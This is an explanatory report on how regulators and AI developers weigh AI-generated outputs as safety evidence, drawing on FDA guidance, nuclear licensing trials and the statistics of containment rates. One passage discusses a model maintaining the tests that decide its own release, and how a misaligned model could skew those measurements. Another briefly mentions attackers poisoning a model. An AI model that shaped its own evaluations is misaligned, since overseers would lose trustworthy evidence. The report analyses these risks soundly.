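# AI system outputs as evidence in safety approvals, and the independent verification of containment projections

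## What does it mean to use an AI system's output as safety evidence?

A safety approval is a decision by a regulator or an operator that a hazardous activity or product may go ahead. Regulators make these decisions about reactors, medicines and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, make a similar decision in-house before they release a new model. The evidence has long included calculations and computer simulations. It now also includes figures from AI systems, many of which learned their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. What such a figure can prove, and who can check it, depends on the AI system's role in the approval.

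In a hypothetical application, an operator seeks approval to start a process that uses a hazardous material. Some of the material will occasionally escape from its vessel by accident, and a barrier around the vessel has to contain it. The operator bases its application on its AI model's projection that the barrier will contain 99% of accidental releases. The projection draws on 100,000 simulated releases and 100 physical tests, and the barrier held in 99 of those tests.

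Containment means keeping a hazard, such as a pathogen, radioactive material or an AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers by itself), inside a set boundary. The containment success rate is the share of challenges to the boundary, such as accidental releases inside it, in which nothing gets out. The rate is easy to misread because it is measured per challenge, not per day or year. A true rate of 99% means roughly one escape per decade if the operator has ten accidental releases a year, but ten escapes a year if it has a thousand. The rate also counts the escape of a trace of material the same as the escape of the whole inventory.

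### Three roles for an AI system

In this application, the AI model is a tool for predicting how a physical barrier will behave. An AI system can also be the thing that needs approval, or it can write or grade the file that the approving body uses to make its decision. Proposals for each of these roles exist in the nuclear industry. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the British nuclear regulator, lists autonomous vehicles that could move nuclear material around a site, machine-learning models that could predict when a component needs maintenance, and generative models that could produce safety documents. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes using large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to review safety files automatically. One reason is the length of the files. The file for an air traffic control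 system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents.

Each role needs a different check. An autonomous vehicle must itself be safe. A predictive model must be accurate enough for its "context of use", the US Food and Drug Administration's term for a model's specific role and scope in addressing a particular question. A file that an AI drafted or graded needs a competent person who has reviewed the reasoning and can take responsibility for it.

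One system can fill all three roles. Suppose the hypothetical operator also lets its model run the ventilation and draft the application. If the model is wrong about how air moves through the building, the error will affect how the fans run, the projection of what escapes, and the text that explains the projection to the approving body.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's published account of how it tested that language model, staff used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Opus 4.6 therefore helped maintain the tests and interpret the results that would inform the decision on its own release. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could use this role to influence the measurements. It judged the risk insignificant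 for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. But the search for such goals may have run on some of the same infrastructure, which weakens that reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment", so a Claude model now also reviews the safety assessment itself.

### How a safety approval works

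The applicant supplies the evidence. The approving body, which may be a regulator or the operator's own authority, weighs it and decides whether to grant approval, often with conditions. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) usually does this by assessing a safety case, as its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explain. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The dutyholder, the organisation responsible for the site, writes and owns the case, as ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) explicitly states.

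Approval usually comes in stages. A new facility has one version of its safety case for the early design, another before construction and another before operation, and ONR may set hold points at particular stages to gain confidence before work continues. The licensee also derives limits and conditions, known as operating rules, from the case, and ONR inspectors check that the licensee has identified, justified and implemented them. In the hypothetical application, one rule might limit the material in the process to the largest amount the physical tests covered. After approval, the licensee reviews the whole case, typically every ten years.

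The safety case first appeared formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to other sectors, including automotive and healthcare, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases*, ONR's June 2026 guide for inspectors, describes the expected reasoning as a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim might be that reactor fuel stays intact as a barrier in normal operation and in anticipated faults. The evidence might be engineering calculations, test results or operating experience, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also includes simulation results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

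The hypothetical application lacks an argument connecting its evidence to its claim. It claims that the barrier will contain 99% of accidental releases, and offers the simulations and the tests as evidence. But it gives no reason to think that the simulated releases resemble real ones, or that the 100 tests included the kinds of release most likely to get through. Feakins and colleagues find the same gap in a published framework for frontier AI, which goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

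An AI developer can be both the applicant and the approving body. Internal teams at Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote a report, which a separate internal team criticised. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then decided which level of safeguards the model required. Anthropic also consulted outside experts. One question was whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could easily have ruled this out. The decision therefore relied on staff impressions and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the work with current or near-future tooling, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tooling.

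### Measured rates and projections

The hypothetical file contains 99% twice, first as a measurement and then as a projection. In the physical tests, the barrier held 99 times out of 100, which is a measured rate. The 99% in the application is a model's estimate of what will happen. The 100,000 simulated releases are also projections, despite their number, because they record the model's outputs and no material moved in any of them. If the model misrepresents how a door seal leaks, it repeats that error in every run that involves the seal.

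A measured rate does not by itself establish what the rate will be in the future. With only 100 tests, a range of true rates remains plausible, which statisticians express as a confidence interval. The tests may also have differed from real accidents, for instance because staff released less material than an accident would or everyone in the building knew that a test was coming.

A measurement of one system likewise becomes an estimate when someone applies it to another. Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report on its models, but it did not produce a new one for Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Opus 4.8 outperformed Mythos in two of the chemical and biological evaluations on its own card, one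 of which concerned evading the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. These two results show that applying the older model's risk profile to the newer one is a projection that needs its own argument, though they do not make Opus 4.8 the more dangerous model overall.

### Verification, validation and independent verification

Engineers who work with simulations distinguish verification from validation. *What is Verification and Validation?*, from the engineering bodies NAFEMS and ASME, gives definitions that it presents as widely accepted. Verification determines whether a computational model accurately represents the underlying mathematical model and its solution, or roughly, whether someone did the calculation correctly. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses.

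The National Academies' *Verification* divides verification into two parts. Code verification checks that the program correctly implements the intended algorithms. Solution verification checks how accurately those algorithms solve the equations for the quantity that matters, which in the hypothetical case is the share of releases that get out. A program can pass both checks and still be wrong about the barrier if, for example, its equations leave out a gap under a door. Only a comparison with physical releases would reveal that error, which is why the 100 tests are useful. If the operator adjusted the model until it reproduced the tests, the match between 99 in 100 and 99% shows little more than that the adjustment worked. The match is some evidence that the model is accurate if the operator finalized the model before running the tests.

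These definitions apply to models built on written equations. A conventional airflow simulation has them, but a model that learned from examples may have no equations for air or seals. Adelard describes current AI applications as generally lacking a specification of expected behaviour and making decisions through an opaque process. A checker can still confirm that such software runs as its programmers intended, but there is little else to verify the model against, so most of the checking has to be validation.

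"Validation" can mean much less in machine learning than a nuclear inspector would assume. Developers use "validation data" during training to see how the model is doing, and normally keep a separate, fully independent set of test data to assess performance. The validation data often come from the same pool as the training data, which can themselves come from randomised simulations. An operator could therefore write, truthfully by its data scientists' standards, that it had validated its model, even if it had never compared the model's output with a physical release.

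Independent verification is a check of a claim by a party that did not produce the claim, does not gain from its acceptance, and can test it against evidence of its own. It can include both verification and validation in the engineers' sense. Even if the operator's staff run the 100 physical tests flawlessly and so validate the model, nobody has independently verified the projection. A consultant who reruns the operator's model on the operator's data will get 99% again, which shows only that the calculation is repeatable. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards, which ONR cites in its guide, call for the organisation responsible for the facility to carry out the safety assessment, and for that assessment then to be independently verified.

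### The approving body's position

The applicant in the hypothetical case has the model and the data, and it stands to gain from approval. It knows which releases it simulated and which it left out, how it chose the 100 tests, and what went wrong in the one that failed. The approving body sees only a number and can ask for more, but it has to know what to ask for, and usually only the applicant can answer.

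Much of this problem is older than AI. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan, killing 14 service personnel. The independent review that followed strongly criticised the aircraft's safety case, and ONR reproduces the findings for its own inspectors. The review concluded that poor safety cases set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, and so became "self-fulfilling prophesies". It also found that audits tended to examine process rather than substance. Feakins and colleagues use the phrase "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm a conclusion already reached. ONR's own list of warning signs includes a "good news culture" and the use of probabilistic analysis to justify doing nothing, without mentioning its uncertainties or biases.

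An inspector with enough time can retrace an engineer's calculation line by line and find the doubtful assumption, but a learned model's output is harder to check because it has no such lines to follow. In its June 2026 guide, ONR takes a first step by expecting dutyholders to be open about where and how they used AI in a safety case, including in drafting, compiling arguments and safety analysis. ONR presents this as the only fundamental change to the standards in a guide that otherwise consolidates older ones. Through this disclosure, the inspector learns that a figure came from an AI system, but the dutyholder must still establish that the figure is fit for its purpose.

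The dutyholder may not be able to do that job either. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on proprietary models that another company owns and can change without notice. If the hypothetical operator built its projection on such a model, it would have the interest in the approval and some of the data, but the model would belong to the vendor. Neither the operator nor the approving body could then be sure that a rerun next year would use the model that produced the 99% figure.

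## Where do approving bodies already rely on AI outputs, and how do they weigh them?

Drug regulators already accept some AI outputs as evidence, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has drafted a method for deciding how much checking an output needs. Nuclear authorities are at an earlier stage. US government laboratories are testing tools that write safety documents from analyses engineers have already done.

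### FDA's seven steps

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for sponsors, the companies that develop drugs and apply for their approval. It covers AI models that produce information or data to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA wants the sponsor to show that a model is credible for one context of use, meaning that there is enough evidence to trust the model in that role. FDA does not propose to certify models as good in general.

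The sponsor defines the question that the model will help answer (step 1), describes the context of use (step 2) and assesses the model risk (step 3). It then plans how to establish the model's credibility (step 4), carries out the plan (step 5), and documents the results and any departures from the plan (step 6). In step 7, either the sponsor or FDA can conclude that the model is not adequate for its context of use. The ideas behind the first three steps come from an ASME standard for physics-based models of medical devices and predate their use for AI.

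Model risk is the possibility that a model's output will lead to a wrong decision with a harmful result. It combines model influence and decision consequence, and rises when either does. Model influence is how much the output counts relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be, given the severity and probability of the harm.

One of FDA's examples concerns a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and lab results, so that low-risk participants can go home. The model will be the only basis for that decision, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly classed as low-risk could have the reaction away from proper treatment,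 so the consequence of a wrong decision is also high. FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

In another example, an AI system inspects images of every vial of an injectable drug to check that it contains the right volume. The manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch. The consequence is still high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors, but the measurements reduce the model's influence to low, and FDA rates the model risk as medium.

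The manufacturer lowered the risk without improving the model, since measuring a vial can expose the model's mistakes. A second AI system trained on the same images would provide much weaker support because it might make the same mistakes.

### Applying the steps to the 99% application

FDA wrote the steps for drugs, but they also work for the hypothetical operator that projects a 99% containment success rate. The operator would first replace "Is the barrier safe?" with a question that a model can help answer, such as whether the barrier will contain at least 99% of accidental releases of up to 50 grams while the ventilation is running normally. This wording makes clear that the model's answer will not cover larger releases or a ventilation failure.

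The operator would define the context of use by stating that the model predicts the share of releases the barrier contains, and that the 100 physical tests are the only other evidence. The decision consequence depends on the material, and is high if an escape could kill someone.

The operator might argue that its physical tests reduce the model's influence, as the measurements did for the vials. That argument works only if the tests cover the conditions in the question and the operator did not use their results to build the model. If the tests involved only small releases, the model alone supports the claim about large ones, so both its influence on that part of the question and the model risk are high.

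Step 4 takes the most work. FDA wants a description of the model's inputs, outputs and structure, and the reasons for choosing that type of model. It also wants the sponsor to describe the data used to develop the model and explain why they are relevant and reliable. They include training data, from which the model learns, and tuning data, which developers use to compare candidate models. Some data scientists call this tuning "validation", but FDA does not.

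The sponsor then evaluates the finished model on test data that are independent of the development data, such as data from a different clinical trial, healthcare system or product batch. If the operator adjusted its model until it reproduced the 100 physical tests, those tests are development data, and the operator needs new tests. It could run another series of releases, perhaps in a room that supplied no data for the model.

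FDA also wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate, an explanation of how the sponsor estimated the uncertainty of the model's predictions, and a description of the model's limitations. If a person will work with the model, the sponsor should evaluate how well the two perform together. This would matter if, for example, the operator's technicians used the model's advice to decide when to seal a room. The application currently gives the 99% figure without any of this information.

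FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the plan with the agency early, and expects stricter performance criteria for high-risk models. Early discussion also makes it harder for a sponsor to choose a more favourable test later, because it has already told the regulator what counts as a pass. The report in step 6 works similarly. If the operator planned 120 physical tests but ran only 100, it would have to disclose the change, and the approving body could ask what happened to the other 20.

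If the model's credibility is insufficient for its risk, FDA says the sponsor can rely less on the model by adding other kinds of evidence, test it more rigorously, develop it with more data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. If none of these is enough, the sponsor has to revise or abandon the context of use. The hypothetical operator could run physical tests with larger releases, limit the amount of material in the process, or seek approval only for the releases it has tested.

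A model that stays in use after approval needs continued monitoring, and a change to it may require the sponsor to repeat parts of the plan. An operator that relies on a vendor's model may not know when the model has changed.

### What FDA leaves to the sponsor

FDA's website labelled the guidance "Not for implementation" in late June 2026, and the US health department's database still listed it as a draft in late July. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. Even a final version would only make recommendations, and sponsors could use another approach that satisfied the law.

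The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) take a similar approach in their joint principles on AI in drug development, published in January 2026. The principles call for a clear context of use and a risk-based approach, but adoption is voluntary (Spontoni, 2026, *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development*).

In September 2026 FDA issued a rule that counts computer modelling as nonclinical evidence, a category that also includes animal studies. The rule will take effect in February 2027 unless significant objections lead FDA to withdraw it. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing*, FDA's separate draft guidance of March 2026 accepts that a method without formal validation may still help address a specific toxicity concern as part of a wider body of evidence. The article adds that FDA's acceptance of a method in one review is not general approval of it.

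Under the seven steps, the sponsor proposes the risk rating, chooses the data, runs the tests and writes the report. FDA can challenge any of this, but in some cases the sponsor may keep the report on file until FDA asks for it, for instance during an inspection. The draft requires only that the test data be independent of the development data. It does not call for anyone outside the sponsor to run the model or collect the test data. An approving body that applied these steps to the 99% application would learn much more about the model, but mostly from the operator.

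### A qualified tool for reading liver biopsies

FDA and EMA can also qualify a tool, which means accepting it for a stated use across drug trials so that each sponsor does not have to justify it again. EMA qualified its first AI tool, AIM-NASH, in March 2025, and FDA followed in December 2025. PathAI developed AIM-NASH for trials of drugs against MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and inflames it. In these trials, pathologists score liver biopsies for fat, inflammation, cell damage and scarring. Changes in the scores help show whether a drug works, but pathologists often disagree about the scores.

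The evidence for AIM-NASH, an AI tool that scores biopsy images, had to show how it compares with expert pathologists and whether it makes the scores more consistent. EMA's committee for human medicines concluded that AIM-NASH readings verified by one expert varied less than readings from the usual method, a consensus of three pathologists. The pathologist still examines the biopsy image, decides whether to accept the tool's scores, and is responsible for the final reading. EMA's qualification of the tool covers a locked version of the model, and a major change may require a new qualification.

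A tool that always scored scarring slightly too low would be consistent but inaccurate. Comparing its scores with those of an expert panel could reveal the error, but only if the panel did not share it, because no instrument measures the correct score. The hypothetical operator has an advantage because an outside checker can measure whether material escapes in a physical test of its barrier.

FDA's own scientists use AI models too. In a presentation of personal views, Tong, a scientist at FDA's National Center for Toxicological Research, describes DeepDILI, a model that predicts whether a drug will injure the liver. Its developers trained it on 753 drugs that FDA approved before 1997 and tested it on 249 approved later. It classified about 70% of the test drugs correctly. Tong compares this with a survey in which rat studies predicted liver injury in humans less than 50% of the time.

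A model with that error rate can help a reviewer who has other evidence and knows how often the model is wrong, but it would be a poor basis for a decision by itself. Testing on later drugs was sensible, since reviewers also apply the model to drugs that came after its training data. But every drug in the test had been approved, while reviewers use the model on new candidates, some of which will prove too toxic to approve. The 70% may not hold for new candidates.

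### Drafting a nuclear safety document

For a nuclear licence application, engineers analyse what could fail, how the plant would respond and how much radioactive material could escape. Someone then writes up the results in the regulator's required format. An AI system that does the analysis produces evidence, so it needs the kind of testing that FDA describes. If AI only drafts the document, it should add no evidence of its own, so a checker can compare the draft with its sources. FDA's draft guidance likewise excludes AI that a sponsor uses to write a submission, provided that this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

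Two American demonstrations in 2026 used AI to draft documents. In March, the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had written a 208-page document in one day. The Department said a team would typically need four to six weeks. Gordian started from a preliminary safety analysis for a generic high-temperature gas reactor, in the format the Department uses to authorise demonstration reactors. It converted this into part of an application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors.

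According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the document was chapter 5 of an application. The expert who reviewed it called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is an engineering label for the first issue of a document, so the expert was praising it as a starting point. A Department spokesperson also said that the tool needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges. In its announcement, the Department praised the output's quality, rigour and depth but did not mention this weakness.

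Confusing a safety limit with an operating range could be dangerous. Suppose a vessel normally runs at 6 to 7 bar and must never exceed 10. If a document gave 10 bar as the top of the operating range, staff could run the vessel with no safety margin. A reader who did not check the source would have little reason to suspect an error, because 10 bar is a real figure for that vessel.

The one-day figure covers only generating the document. Experts had already written the safety analyses that Gordian used, along with detailed instructions for each drafting step. Neither account gives the length of the expert's review or the number of errors the expert found. The Department described Gordian's output as "computed and verified, not inferred", but it was still developing a way to grade the tool's performance.

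### Idaho's test of an AI-written chapter

Idaho National Laboratory, a Department laboratory that took part in the Everstar project, published a more detailed test of a different tool. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a pre-release Microsoft product to write the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The chapter described a test facility at the laboratory hosting a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The tool retrieved passages from design documents and engineering calculations, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the text.

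The evaluation had three parts. The team gave the same prompt for one section to Microsoft's tool and to two newer chatbots, ChatGPT running GPT-5.2 and Claude running Sonnet 4.6. The team also varied the settings that control how Microsoft's tool retrieves sources, and asked nuclear safety analysts to review the whole chapter.

The team scored the three versions of the section from 1 to 5 on factual correctness, technical language, completeness and the quality of their references. Claude averaged 5, ChatGPT 3.3 and Microsoft's tool 2.5. One error was in the containment building's maximum leak rate. The design document set it at 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a given pressure, and Claude and ChatGPT both gave that number. Microsoft's tool gave 10,500, which none of the sources supported, so a building that leaked at 9,000 would meet the draft's limit despite exceeding the real one.

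This error shows that drafting and analysis are harder to separate in practice than in principle. The tool was supposed to copy a result, but it produced a new one. Because the change affects a safety figure, FDA's exclusion for AI that only writes a submission would not clearly apply to a tool that could make this error.

The retrieval settings also affected the content. One setting controls how closely a passage must match the request before the tool can use it. With a low threshold, the draft included features that are common at nuclear sites but had no clear basis in this facility's documents. With the strictest threshold, it left out details such as the wind and snow loads. Another setting controls how much consecutive passages overlap. With no overlap, the draft covered the reactor building well but did not reliably include the cooling systems. An approving body would therefore need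 to know the settings as well as the model's name. Even then, it could not expect to reproduce the draft, because the output varies from run to run.

The safety analysts found the chapter wordy and repetitive, with leftover instructions and fragments of conversation between the tool's AI agents. More seriously, it described systems that belong to other reactor types and that this reactor does not have, including emergency core cooling and boric acid to control the reaction. It also gave the reactor's thermal power as 600 megawatts, although the facility can only host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. Still, the analysts considered it a useful starting point and estimated that it would halve the time to produce the document.

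The 50% figure is a projection the analysts made after reading one chapter. Nobody timed a team correcting the draft against a team writing from scratch. Sinha Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was qualitative, that the software was unfinished, and that there is no objective standard for AI-written nuclear documents. Some of the errors may be specific to GPT-4o, which was due to leave the government cloud service at the end of March 2026. Newer models scored better, which supports this, though those scores come from one section.

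The laboratory had planned a stronger test. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, proposed comparing the AI's safety analysis with the one the Department had already approved for the facility. Reviewers independent of those who wrote the approved version would make the comparison. Department staff would then conduct a mock regulatory review using the criteria for real submissions. But the team used a newer template with a very different structure, so it could not compare the two documents section by section. The 2026 evaluation does not report a mock review.

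The plan also said that the laboratory's approach could cut writing time and regulatory review time by up to 50%. The Department's March announcement attributes this claim, in almost the same words, to "a recent study". The claim predates the test, which produced an estimate for writing time but not for review time.

### The case against generative AI in licensing

In a report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that tools like these rest on a misunderstanding of licensing, which exists so that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. Engineers explore design choices and work out why the plant is safe, and the documents record that reasoning. If a model writes the documents, the operator may not have done the reasoning, even if the documents contain no mistakes.

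Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that a model can produce text that looks compliant but contains subtle errors and omissions. Reviewers may miss these, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other information. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that a review careful enough to catch the errors would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite NASA researchers who found no evidence that language models can appropriately generate the arguments in a safety case. They are also concerned that attackers could corrupt a model or its data so that an unsafe plant appears safe, and that sensitive nuclear information could be exposed.

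The Department and the laboratory stress how much work the current process takes. Sinha Roy and colleagues note that the NRC's review of the reactor company NuScale's application took more than 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages. In response to the worry about understanding, the Department says that experts do the design and validate the result, while AI speeds up the work in between. It also says that Gordian found missing and inconsistent information across its source documents, which human reviewers might have overlooked through several rounds of review.

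The objection about understanding is strongest when a model works out the hazards or builds the safety argument. It is weaker for the Everstar demonstration, where experts had already analysed the reactor and the tool converted their work into another format. The Idaho chapter falls in between, because it included an overview of the safety case. One reviewer said that a section described specific systems when it should have explained how the safety case would be developed.

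The Idaho results confirm that subtle errors occur, such as the one in the leak rate. But some of Guerra and Khlaaf's numbers do not apply well to the licensing tools. They contrast the 95 to 99% reliability that they say nuclear systems need with a test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly. The licensing tools have a different task, which is to draft from documents that the user supplies. Guerra and Khlaaf also support their claim about review time with a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, but software development in early 2025 may not resemble nuclear licensing.

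Neither side has measured whether checking an AI's draft takes less time than writing one to the same standard. A trial could settle much of this by having some analysts correct AI drafts containing known errors while others write the same sections unaided, then comparing the hours spent and the errors that remain.

### What nuclear licensing leaves to the applicant

Neither demonstration shows how an approving body should treat an AI-written application, because neither account describes a review by a regulator. The evaluators were also not fully independent, because the Department, which itself authorises reactors, funds the programme behind the Idaho evaluation and took part in the Everstar project.

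The NRC plans to use AI in its own work as well. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by the agency's chief AI officer, Flanders, lists reviews of licence renewals and of applications to increase a reactor's power among the uses the agency is developing or already introducing. Everstar's partners also plan an AI agent to check AI-written documents against NRC guidance before submission. One AI system could then write an application, a second could check it for the applicant, and a third could help the regulator review it.

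An approving body can check a draft against the applicant's source documents if it receives them, and it would catch the false leak rate that way. But it still relies on the applicant for the calculations behind those documents, for the completeness of the set, and for the claim that qualified staff understood and reviewed the result. If the hypothetical operator used such a tool to write its application, a faithful draft would repeat the 99% from the operator's model. Comparing the draft with the source documents would not show whether the model was right about the barrier.

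## How much testing stands behind a containment success rate?

The only direct evidence about the barrier in the hypothetical application is the 100 physical tests, in which it held 99 times. What these tests prove depends on what the operator counted and on arithmetic that an approving body can do itself.

### What the operator counted

A containment success rate is a fraction, and the operator chose what to count in both parts of it. The denominator is the number of challenges, meaning releases that the barrier had to contain. If a barrier contained 99 of 100 releases and the operator also counted 900 routine transfers in which nothing left the vessel, the record would rise from 99% to 99.9%, or 999 in 1,000, although the barrier had faced no additional releases.

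The number of successes depends on what counts as a failure. If the sensors outside the barrier cannot detect less than a gram, smaller escapes count as successes. Better sensors might have found traces in three more tests, which would have lowered the rate for the same barrier to 96%. Leaving out tests can also raise the rate. If a sensor broke down during five further tests and the operator excluded them, the true rate could be as low as 99 in 105, or 94.3%.

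The operator also chose the mix of tests. Suppose that 90 of the tests used small releases, 10 used large ones, and the one failure involved a large release. The barrier then contained every small release and 90% of the large ones. If half of all real accidents are large, the same results suggest an overall rate of 95%.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that testing predicts a computer program's reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use, and that a program that is reliable at one site may not be at another. Existing test cases are often not representative, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026).

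The same applies to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a company's research lab, points out that the measured rate of harm can change with the testers' methods, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker or the sampling, even if the model stays the same.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) goes further than FDA's early discussions with sponsors. It proposes fixing the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions publicly and in advance, with regulators helping to set the range.

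### The interval around 99 in 100

If the definitions are sound, the tests resemble real accidents, and no test influences another, we can calculate a range of plausible true success rates. The exact Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 94.6% to 99.97%.

A barrier with a true rate of 94.6% would contain 99 or more releases in only 2.5% of such test series, and one with a true rate of 99.97% would let at least one release out in only 2.5% of them. The "95%" means that if the tests were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would include the true rate. It does not mean that this barrier's true rate has a 95% chance of being inside this interval.

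Expressed as failure rates, the interval runs from about 0.03% to about 5.4% of releases, so the worst plausible barrier fails roughly 200 times as often as the best.

The operator's claim of 99% lies inside the interval, but so do many lower rates. The chance of exactly one failure in 100 tests is about 37% if the true rate is 99%, and about 27% if it is 98%. The result is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely at 99% as at 98%.

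Kaur uses the same kind of ratio to work out how much a safety evaluation can prove. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14. The same result favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3, so a clean result of a given size shows less when the harm is rarer.

### What a clean record would show

If all 100 tests had succeeded, the operator could have used the rule of three. When something has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, if n is more than 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

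The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n tests, which is (1−p)^n if each test fails with probability p. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A hundred tests without a failure would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3%, or that the containment success rate is at least about 97%.

To show a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, the operator would need 299 tests without a failure, and to show 99.9% it would need 2,995. Both figures use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% allowance for error on the low side, because the approving body is worried only about a rate that is too low. The Clopper-Pearson interval above splits the allowance between the two ends. With a one-sided bound, 99 successes in 100 tests show a rate of at least 95.3%.

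Each failure raises the number of tests needed. Showing a 99% success rate takes 473 tests with one failure and 628 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns control software that learns by trial and error, gives figures for a looser target, a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. Meeting that target takes 45 tests with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

The operator already has one failure, so it might plan to run 373 more tests and hope that they all succeed. The calculation is valid only if the operator fixed the total of 473 before it started testing. If it checks the results at 299, 473 and 628 tests and stops at the first pass, a poor barrier has three chances to pass. For a barrier just short of 99%, the chance of passing rises from 5% to about 9%.

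Developers of AI systems face the same temptation, because they often test, look at the results and decide whether to continue. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that recalculates an upper bound after every test and accounts for all the earlier looks, so the developer can stop whenever the bound is low enough.

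Their bound limits the probability that the next run will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen. Developers can fix the failures they know about, so this is the risk that remains. The work builds on the Good-Turing estimator, which statisticians also use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will be from a new species. In its simplest form, the estimator divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations.

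In the 100 hypothetical tests, one type of failure, say a leaking door seal, occurred once. The estimated chance that the next release will escape in some new way is therefore about 1%, even if the operator has repaired the seal perfectly. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single failure, but it shows why the operator cannot drop the failed test after the repair and claim 99 successes in 99 tests.

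### From a rate per challenge to a risk per year

People near the site care whether something will get out this year or during the life of the plant. If the barrier contains each release with probability r, and the releases are independent, the chance that it contains all n is r^n. The table shows the result for an operator with 50 accidental releases a year.

| True containment success rate | Expected escapes per year | Chance of no escape in one year | Chance of no escape in ten years |
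|---|---|---|---|
| 94.6% | 2.7 | 6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |
| 99.97% | 0.015 | 99% | 86% |

The 100 tests are compatible with every row. An approving body that relied on them alone could be approving a plant that will probably have no escape in a decade, or one that will have several every year.

The number of releases is also an estimate. If the true containment rate is 99%, the chance of no escape falls from 61% to 45% in a busy year with 80 releases.

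The approving body can also start from the risk it will accept and work back to the number of tests. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the chance of no escapes in a given period is at least 90%. The operator then needs about 28 tests, all without an escape, for every release it expects in that period. At 50 releases a year, that is about 1,400 tests for one year and 14,200 for ten.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that simple limits like the rule of three can also be too pessimistic when combined. Suppose a site has ten barriers and tests each one 300 times without a failure. The rule gives each barrier a failure rate of at most 1%. Adding these limits gives the site up to a 10% chance of an escape if each barrier faces one release. But a site with that much total risk would almost certainly have had failures in its 3,000 tests. Taken together, the results support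 a limit of about 1% for the whole site.

### Tests that repeat each other

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Suppose instead that the operator designed ten release scenarios and ran each one ten times. The runs within a scenario share the same room, quantity of material and perhaps door seal, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

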